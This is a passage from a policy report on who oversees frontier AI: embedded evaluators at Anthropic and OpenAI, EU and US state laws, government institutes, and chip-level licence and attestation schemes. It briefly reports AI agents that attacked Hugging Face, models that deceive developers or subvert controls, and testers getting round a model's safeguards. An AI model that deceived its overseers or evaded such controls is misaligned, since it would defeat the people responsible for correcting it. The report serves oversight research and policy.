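| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Editorial control, but no results about internal-only models | Full editorial control, and release of findings and evidence |
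| Stop authority | None announced | None announced | Not requested |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company is developing three levels of access. Evaluators on the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is on the third. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is on the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

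Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The joint group appears to breach the Forum's condition about other commercial business. The arrangement also resembles Gujarat's old audit system, although a report too favorable to Anthropic could damage Accenture's credibility with its other clients.

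OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, tests can provoke it, it has happened during internal use, and anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on several studies, so its staff know what to look for, but they may also be judging methods they helped to develop.

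METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests can detect deception and manipulation. Transluce planned to start in early December, so its findings will not be available before 2027.

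The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also relayed a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an evaluator that reports mainly to a developer is not much of a check on that developer.

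The OpenAI agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter two months earlier, in a personal capacity. An evaluator who insisted on the Forum's conditions might have got no access. Transluce also expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Still, its acceptance of limited access shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when a company can choose a different one.

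Anthropic's terms come much closer to the pledge, and they improved during negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks then said Anthropic had recently become more open. Publicity may have helped, but the timing could be a coincidence.

### Secrets, and the people who know them

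The companies' main argument for limits is that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and knowing how one company had made its training more efficient could save the other months of work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture for this reason, but says it tries to share such details when a risk assessment needs them. It also keeps the embedded team's work from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a small internal group may see.

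A second argument is that if an evaluator publishes exactly how an AI system got round its controls, someone may copy the method before other companies have fixed the flaw. Neither argument justifies hiding that a risk exists. The Forum's letter sets a sensible limit by allowing temporary redactions that protect particular interests.

OpenAI's redaction rules are looser. A larger gap in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish what it finds about that model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing, so a public report confined to released models might have left them out. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

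Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but also alerts it to which conversations are producing awkward information.

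Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

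By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed staff in a disputed case involving their contact with outside evaluators. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, and a dismissal does not by itself prove retaliation. But employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less, leaving out even things they are entitled to say.

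The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who talk to them. An engineer with a family and a visa that depends on the job has more to lose from an honest conversation than the evaluator does. A rule letting staff speak privately to an embedded evaluator about safety, without telling a manager, would help both the engineer and the evaluation.

Even with full access, an evaluator may lack the time or the methods to use it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that the researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents and would miss whatever they did not reach. He would still rather have them there, and in the same article John Strand of Black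 Hills Information Security calls their arrival the best news he had seen all week.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to know whether a model's test results are a good guide to its behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Embedding evaluators in the company may help with the problem Mallen describes, because they can examine how employees actually use a model and compare that with its behaviour in tests.

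Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out a difference in numbers, since large banks have whole teams of examiners. Bank examiners also work for an agency that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can publish a criticism and hope that Anthropic, its customers or a legislator will respond.

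### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It had received about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and had interviewed staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had some disagreements among themselves, but believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

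An outsider could hardly have made this estimate, because it relied partly on scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate also matters for oversight. If models improve twice as fast, they advance twice as far during a six-month safety review, and an evaluator's knowledge may be badly out of date within months.

METR also wrote that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks (standard tests) in the past year as in the previous two combined. That comparison does not by itself show that the pace of progress had doubled since the year before. If a score rose by 4 points in the first year, 6 in the second and 10 in the third, the third year would match the first two combined, but its pace would be only about 1.7 times that of the second. METR had other evidence for its estimate, but readers cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted many of the details.

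McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help competitors and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, though both favour the same redactions. A second evaluator with access to the full report could say whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion without revealing that evidence to anyone else.

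Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the report appeared, so the rapid progress that alarmed a safety researcher was not purely bad news for the company, because investors might welcome it. Independence is better tested when an evaluator reaches a conclusion that the company would prefer not to hear, as METR had done earlier in the year.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion, but did not claim that the risk was high. When METR published the review in May, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

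The review shows that METR was willing to criticise a company it depended on for access. It also shows that criticism made after a release can do little to affect that release when the company does not need the evaluator's approval.

### Which functions have left the companies

Outside evaluators now do some of the capability measurement. METR's reports contain findings that AI companies had not published, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies still choose their evaluators and decide how much most of them may see. They also supply the computers and models the evaluators work with, so a company could end an assessment early by withdrawing these, without cutting the evaluators' pay.

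METR does so much of this work that it is becoming a single point of failure. It investigated the Hugging Face breach, was looking into Anthropic's incidents that autumn, and estimated Anthropic's pace of development. It is also the only organisation with an embedded role at both companies. Its experience makes it an obvious choice each time, but if its methods miss a danger, that danger could go unnoticed at both companies, just as one faulty scenario at Irregular affected several customers. Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio offer some protection because they study different questions, but this also means they will seldom check METR's findings.

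Outside certification has barely begun. METR's verdict on the February report was close to a formal judgement, but METR was assessing the quality of an argument, not applying a published standard that a model must meet. The Forum's own standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which evaluators work, so an evaluation can fully meet it even if it finds that the model is dangerous.

AI companies still authorise their own releases, except where a law provides otherwise. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way round its safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version before its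 release. The fix may have worked, but OpenAI did not need the institute's agreement to release the model.

The new agreements do not change who maintains the resources either. No evaluator holds a key to the model weights or can cut off the computing power. The developer can still release a model alone, and no evaluator can block it. The White House accord, under which OpenAI says it made its November agreements, is voluntary and does not change this.

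## What laws and public institutes measure, certify and authorise

Companies can release a model without outside approval only because the law allows it. A legislature could require independent certification before release, or let a regulator withdraw a model that fails a test. The European Union has partly done both. American states have mostly required companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

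### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and recognising people by their faces. To check these systems, it adapts a scheme that the EU already uses for products such as lifts and medical devices:

1. A notifying authority in each member country approves and monitors the organisations that want to certify AI systems.
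2. An approved organisation, called a notified body, examines a provider's documents and quality controls. It runs its own tests if the provider's are inadequate, then issues or refuses a certificate.
3. The provider declares that the system complies with the act, puts the CE mark on it and sells it.
4. A market surveillance authority investigates systems already on sale and can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall them.

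The act also separates duties inside the notifying authority, where the people who assess an applicant are not allowed to decide whether to approve it. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. But the provider chooses the notified body and pays its fee, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. A notified body that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, although the notifying authority can suspend or withdraw the body's approval.

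Where the act requires a certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system without one, and the notified body must suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system later falls short and the provider doesn't fix it. These rules are the closest equivalent in any of these laws to the certification step in the Heron example.

However, most providers of the listed systems will never deal with a notified body. A company that sells software for recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams assesses its own product. Apart from products that already have their own certification rules, the act requires a notified body only for biometric systems, and only when the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. According to the act's preamble, this is because professional certifiers still have limited experience of these risks. If the police or immigration authorities will use the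 biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so it may later have to investigate a system it certified.

The rules for notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers do not yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a law that came into force in July 2026, postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

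### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the act contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face in a station to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose a system wrongly matches 50 passers-by to people on a watch list, and an officer accepts a wrong match one time in five. One officer would accept 10 of the 50. Two officers whose errors were independent would both accept only 2 (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). But they are looking at the same two photographs, which the system paired because the faces look alike, so the officers will often make the same mistakes. The number they both accept would probably be between 2 and 10.

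The word "separately" suggests an independent check, as when a second nurse calculates the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. The preamble is less strict. It allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and it suggests an automatic log of the two verifications may be enough. Such a log can show that two people recorded a verification, but not whether the second already knew the first person's view.

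EU or national law may also waive the two-check rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong match does some of its worst harm in these settings because it can lead to an arrest. The exception makes more sense when officers have only seconds to act than when they have hours.

### The Commission's combined powers over general-purpose models

The act gives the European Commission most of the public powers over frontier developers' models. Acting through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and judge whether the provider has complied. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever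 is higher.

The provider still does most of the measurement. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but does not require a third party to take part. A provider also needs no licence or Commission approval to release a model, although the Commission can stop one.

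Concentrating these powers in the Commission is less dangerous because it can only restrict models, so it cannot wrongly give one new power, though it may fail to act when it should. The Commission also promotes the European AI industry, which is a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. And since no national regulator can enforce these rules in its place, persuading the Commission to hold back is enough to prevent their enforcement. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

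A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The court protects well against excessive punishment, but neither outside body can order a recall if the Commission decides against one.

The Commission's technical advice comes partly from evaluators who also work with AI companies. Schwab and colleagues report that METR has a contract to help the AI Office develop ways to assess whether people could lose control of a model. Since METR also works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, a weakness in its methods could affect both the companies and their European regulator.

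### Illinois and its annual audit

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's was the first, followed by New York's RAISE Act and, in July 2026, Illinois' SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three as very similar except for one part of the Illinois law. All three require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on their models, and tell state officials about catastrophic risks and serious incidents.

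Illinois also requires developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners wanted the same requirement in the two earlier laws, but it was dropped from both. New York's law therefore requires no independent auditor, so nobody has to choose or pay one.

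The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribe, but they don't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

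The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. This is closer to certification than to capability measurement, since the auditor need not test any model. The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to delay a model only if the model can break into well-defended computers. The auditor could confirm that Alder kept this promise without asking whether the threshold should have been lower. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's plan for federal legislation, calls the first question compliance and the second adequacy. The Illinois audit mainly covers compliance.

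The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives the redacted copy. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security.

A bad report does not by itself stop a model or trigger a penalty. If it shows that the developer broke the law or its own framework, the Illinois attorney general may sue for up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. For a company with annual sales of 20 billion dollars, that penalty would matter mainly because of the publicity, while the largest EU fine would be 600 million dollars.

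The law also protects employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities, managers with authority over them, or certain colleagues who can investigate the problem. It does not list the auditor, which is odd because the auditor is there to look for such problems. An engineer who knows that somebody switched off a monitor therefore has clearer protection for telling the attorney general than for telling the auditor, although other laws may help.

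Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Most parts of the definition require serious harm, such as an injury or more than 50 deaths. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 might have qualified only under the remaining part, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. That part applies only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

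From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The law gives the state agency no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. MultiState says only the attorneys general can enforce the three laws, but the Illinois agency can itself charge a developer 1,000 dollars a day for failing to file.

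### California's voluntary verifiers

California's SB 813 became law in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's official digests, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and says that the verifiers must remain independent of the companies they assess.

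The state therefore approves the verifiers, as a notifying authority does in Europe, but no developer has to hire one, so a developer that expects to do badly can avoid being assessed. The official digest of the final law does not specify who pays the verifiers, and it mentions no penalty for a bad finding.

Earlier versions of California's SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to seek certification by offering legal protections that the final digest does not mention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a draft that gave a company immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. Another version only created a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Either protection would also have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient certifier, because an easily obtained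 certificate would have protected them in court as well as any other.

For a time, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a separate proposal for a state register of AI auditors, also passed. The final digest has no such condition, so California can designate verifiers without waiting for the register.

Both states rely on independent auditors, but the profession barely exists, and ARI judges that there is no healthy market for independent verification yet. If only two or three firms are competent to audit frontier developers in 2028, each will audit several competitors, and a flaw in one firm's method could mislead the public about every developer it audits.

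### Washington's voluntary approach

Congress had not made any of this a federal requirement by the autumn of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause. The plan would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate a model before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the results. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have little effect even on when the model was released. Khan contrasts this with a proposal Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

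OpenAI also wanted the federal law to replace the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could abolish the state rules before CAISI had developed the methods to enforce new ones, leaving a period when neither could be enforced. Illinois' law handles this better because it lets a developer follow a federal rule instead only if that rule requires audits at least as demanding as the state's.

The federal government has meanwhile relied on agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a bad audit would bring a company embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty under the accord.

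Political pressure may already affect model releases more than the formal rules do. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI wants Congress to legislate, so it has a reason to emphasise the present system's disorder. But if the claim is right, the White House can now decide which models are released without a published standard. It might use that power to stop a dangerous model, but officials could also hold back a company they disliked or approve one they favoured, and outsiders would have no standard for judging either decision.

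### What the British and American institutes can compel

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has some of the world's most experienced testers of frontier models. It examines what models can do, whether they help people do harm they could not do alone, and how well their safeguards work. Schwab and colleagues note that it has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. It can publish its findings and warn ministers, but it cannot compel a company to submit a model or fix it, and it cannot delay a release.

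CAISI has a similar position in the US Department of Commerce, as part of the standards agency NIST. It tests models that companies submit by agreement. As part of the federal government, it can draw on classified intelligence and specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, which private evaluators generally lack. Khan cautions that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use this knowledge do not yet exist in workable form.

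Such institutes should arguably remain without the power to punish, because a company may be more willing to show an awkward result to a tester who cannot fine it. Crash investigators and nuclear inspectors do not issue penalties either, but in their fields another body can act on their findings. No British regulator has a comparable power to hold back a frontier model.

The table groups the main powers under three of the four oversight functions. The fourth, resource maintenance, does not appear because none of these laws removes the model weights or computing power from the company's control.

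| Where | Capability measurement | Certification | Authorisation | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, and a notified body in some cases | The provider or a notified body | No licence, but market surveillance authorities can stop sales | No certificate, or an order to correct, withdraw or recall |
| EU, general-purpose models | The provider, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission judges compliance | No licence, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Restriction, recall or a fine |
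| Illinois | The developer | An auditor whom the developer hires | The developer | A lawsuit, if the developer broke the law |
| California | The developer, with approved verifiers if it wants them | Approved verifiers, voluntarily | The developer | No penalty under SB 813 |
| New York | The developer | Nobody | The developer | A lawsuit, if the developer broke the law |
| US federal government | The developer, and CAISI by agreement | An external auditor under the accord | The developer, perhaps under political pressure | No legal penalty under the accord |
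| United Kingdom | The developer, and the AI Security Institute by agreement | Nobody | The developer | A published finding or a warning to ministers |

### Twenty jurisdictions and their missing links

Schwab and colleagues looked for the same gap in nineteen countries and territories and the European Union. They chose places that have no frontier developer but influence how others use AI, which excluded the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI. They found 101 relevant documents, from statutes to national strategies, and classified each provision by what it required, of whom and with what legal force. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each place.

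The search found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, but only six were in binding law. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves and thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions allowing either. Most of the 136 named a kind of test without stating what result would count as a failure.

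Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had a public body for evaluating AI, but only the EU's AI Office had enforcement powers. The ten bodies without them included those in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore. Where companies had to assess the wider risks of their own systems, the rules seldom required them to send the results to an authority, so authorities might never see a worrying assessment.

The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They chose the places deliberately, so the proportions do not describe the world as a whole. They based their categories partly on EU law, which makes it less surprising that the EU scored best. They also counted what documents require, not what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a rule without legal force may still be effective there. The paper is a draft,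 and its main table lists Taiwan as having evaluation provisions while its text says Taiwan has none. These limits cast little doubt on the central finding, because it is fairly easy to check whether an institute has enforcement powers.

On an organisation chart, many of these countries appear to have separated their duties, with an institute testing models, a ministry setting policy and a regulator handling complaints. In the Heron example, however, the separate bodies were also connected, so a bad result at any stage stopped the release until somebody dealt with it.

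In Britain, nobody has to act on an equally bad result. The developer can decide on a release alone, and the institute has no power to stop it, even jointly with others. Giving the institute its own power to stop releases would fix this, but companies might then be less candid with it. A smaller change would be to require a named regulator to respond publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time, much as the American aviation regulator must respond to crash investigators. The regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain why.

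## Who holds the chips, the model weights and the evaluators' money

An order to stop an AI model works only if whoever controls the computers carries it out. Suppose the licensing agency refuses to renew Heron's licence after a serious accident. If Alder owns the data centre and holds the only key to the weights, it can keep Heron running while the agency goes to court. The threat of a fine may deter Alder, but it is still a sufficient coalition by itself, and the other bodies cannot physically stop Heron by refusing.

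If Alder rents its chips instead of owning them, the cloud company that supplies them can switch Heron off even if the testing institute, the certification body and the agency all want it to continue. It might do so over an unpaid bill, or because it sells a competing model. This gives the cloud company an unplanned veto over Heron's operation unless Alder can quickly move to another supplier.

### How a chip licence would work

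Heron's custodian checks the agency's licence before it unlocks the weights. Several researchers have proposed building a similar check into the chips, which would stop working without a current permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the permission to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once that amount is used up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new permission.

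Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a circuit for this purpose. Each AI chip would contain thousands of copies, and each copy would control a small but essential part of the chip:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's usage allowance is zero.
2. The circuit generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
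4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into it. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a fixed amount.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

An owner cannot use a licence twice, because each licence is valid for only one random number. The public key can check signatures but cannot produce them, so the chip holds no secret that its owner could use to write licences. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

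Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an owner could block any message telling a chip to stop, so the allowance has to run out. Blocking a licence only makes the chip stop sooner. If each licence covered one day's computing, the agency could stop Heron within about a day of full use by not signing any more, but a two-day failure of the agency's own computers would stop Heron too. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, to leave time for repairs. Companies would probably press for longer ones, much as the military's wish for readiness weakened civilian custody of nuclear cores.

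### Who signs

A chip could also require several signatures. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need the signature of any one of a group of governments, a majority of them, or all of them. With five governments, the first rule would let any one of them approve a licence alone, the second would require three to agree, and the third would let any one of them block it.

| Signatures needed | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them |
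|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | Any one government | All five together |
| Any three of five | Any three | Any three |
| All five | All five together | Any one government |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative. It rates this kind of joint control over training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. One unsolved problem is what to do when a government fails to answer. Anyone who cuts off that government's network can stop the chips if silence counts as refusal, or remove its veto if silence counts as consent.

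People could not review each signature. In one estimate, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, so officials would have to set a policy and leave the signing to computers. Whoever administered those computers might be able to act alone, like the administrator who could reset both clerks' passwords in the accounts office.

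A more fine-grained version would allow chips to run only jobs that a verifier had signed in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put this two to five years away and warned that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Companies already withhold details of their algorithms from most evaluators.

The size of a licence can also depend on more than one body. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which people affected by an AI agent commit units of a special currency for or against it. Stronger net support releases more computing, up to a separately certified safety ceiling. The voters cannot raise that ceiling, and the certifier cannot start the agent without their support. The scheme is only for agents whose harm people can reverse.

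### Showing what a chip has run

A licence limits how much a chip computes, but overseers may also want to know what it computes. Attestation is a signed report from a device about its own state. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 chip during manufacture. The chip starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature, then uses its key to sign a report that an outsider can check.

Attesting a workload would require the report to cover the AI model as well. The certification body could record a fingerprint of Heron, a short code calculated from its weights and safeguards that changes if anyone alters them. The chip would calculate the fingerprint of whatever it had loaded and include it in the signed report. If the two codes matched, the custodian would know that the chip had loaded the certified version, but not whether the certification body had been right to certify it.

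Petrie and colleagues would extend this to whole data centres. A second processor beside each AI chip would keep receipts for the work done, and an auditor would compare the total with the data centre's capacity. Suppose a centre can supply 100 units of computing a month. If receipts show 60 units for Heron, 30 for weather forecasts and 10 idle, no capacity was left for a secret training run. If they account for only 85 units, the operator would have to explain the other 15. Complete receipts would still not reveal intentions, because searching for software flaws looks much the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

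All this relies on the chip's own report, and therefore on its manufacturer. A check from outside the chip would give the auditor a second source. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew while it trained models, served users and did unrelated work. Mathematical proofs are another option, since a verifier can check them without trusting the chip. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven problems that researchers must solve to make such proofs practical, and its cost breakdowns cover only running models, light retraining and small-scale training.

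### What exists in 2026

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use | Cloud companies suspend accounts; Nvidia's software reports where chips are; some chips attest their identity and configuration |
| Prototype or laboratory test | Evaluations in which the tester cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions; checks on a chip's electric current |
| Proposed | Licence circuits in AI chips; licences that several governments sign; advance approval of each job |

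The closest commercial product to a chip licence is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor they already own. Ansari cites estimates that governance features in AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in 2026, the features would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. Experts disagree about whether such features could ever satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

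Nvidia now sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers install a program that sends data about each chip's health, use and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. The software can also show where a chip is, but it cannot switch the chip off (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). That choice reassures customers who fear a hidden off-switch, but it also means that Nvidia could detect a smuggled chip and be unable to disable it.

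On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the program. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and that the cryptographic attestation works only on its two newest generations of chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the number of chips covered at more than 100,000. This is a modest share of the chips in use, since a year earlier the US government had approved sales of up to 70,000 to just two Gulf companies.

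Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

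Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should instead be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but Gujarat's unannounced re-checks support the point. Even with such inspections, the act would help officials find chips but not control what the chips compute.

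### A few suppliers

Most frontier developers depend on a small group of suppliers. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services. Google also designs its own AI chips, trains frontier models and has invested in Anthropic, so its interests as a supplier and as a competitor may conflict.

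These suppliers could not all stop a model equally quickly.

| Supplier or authority | What it could withhold | When a developer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
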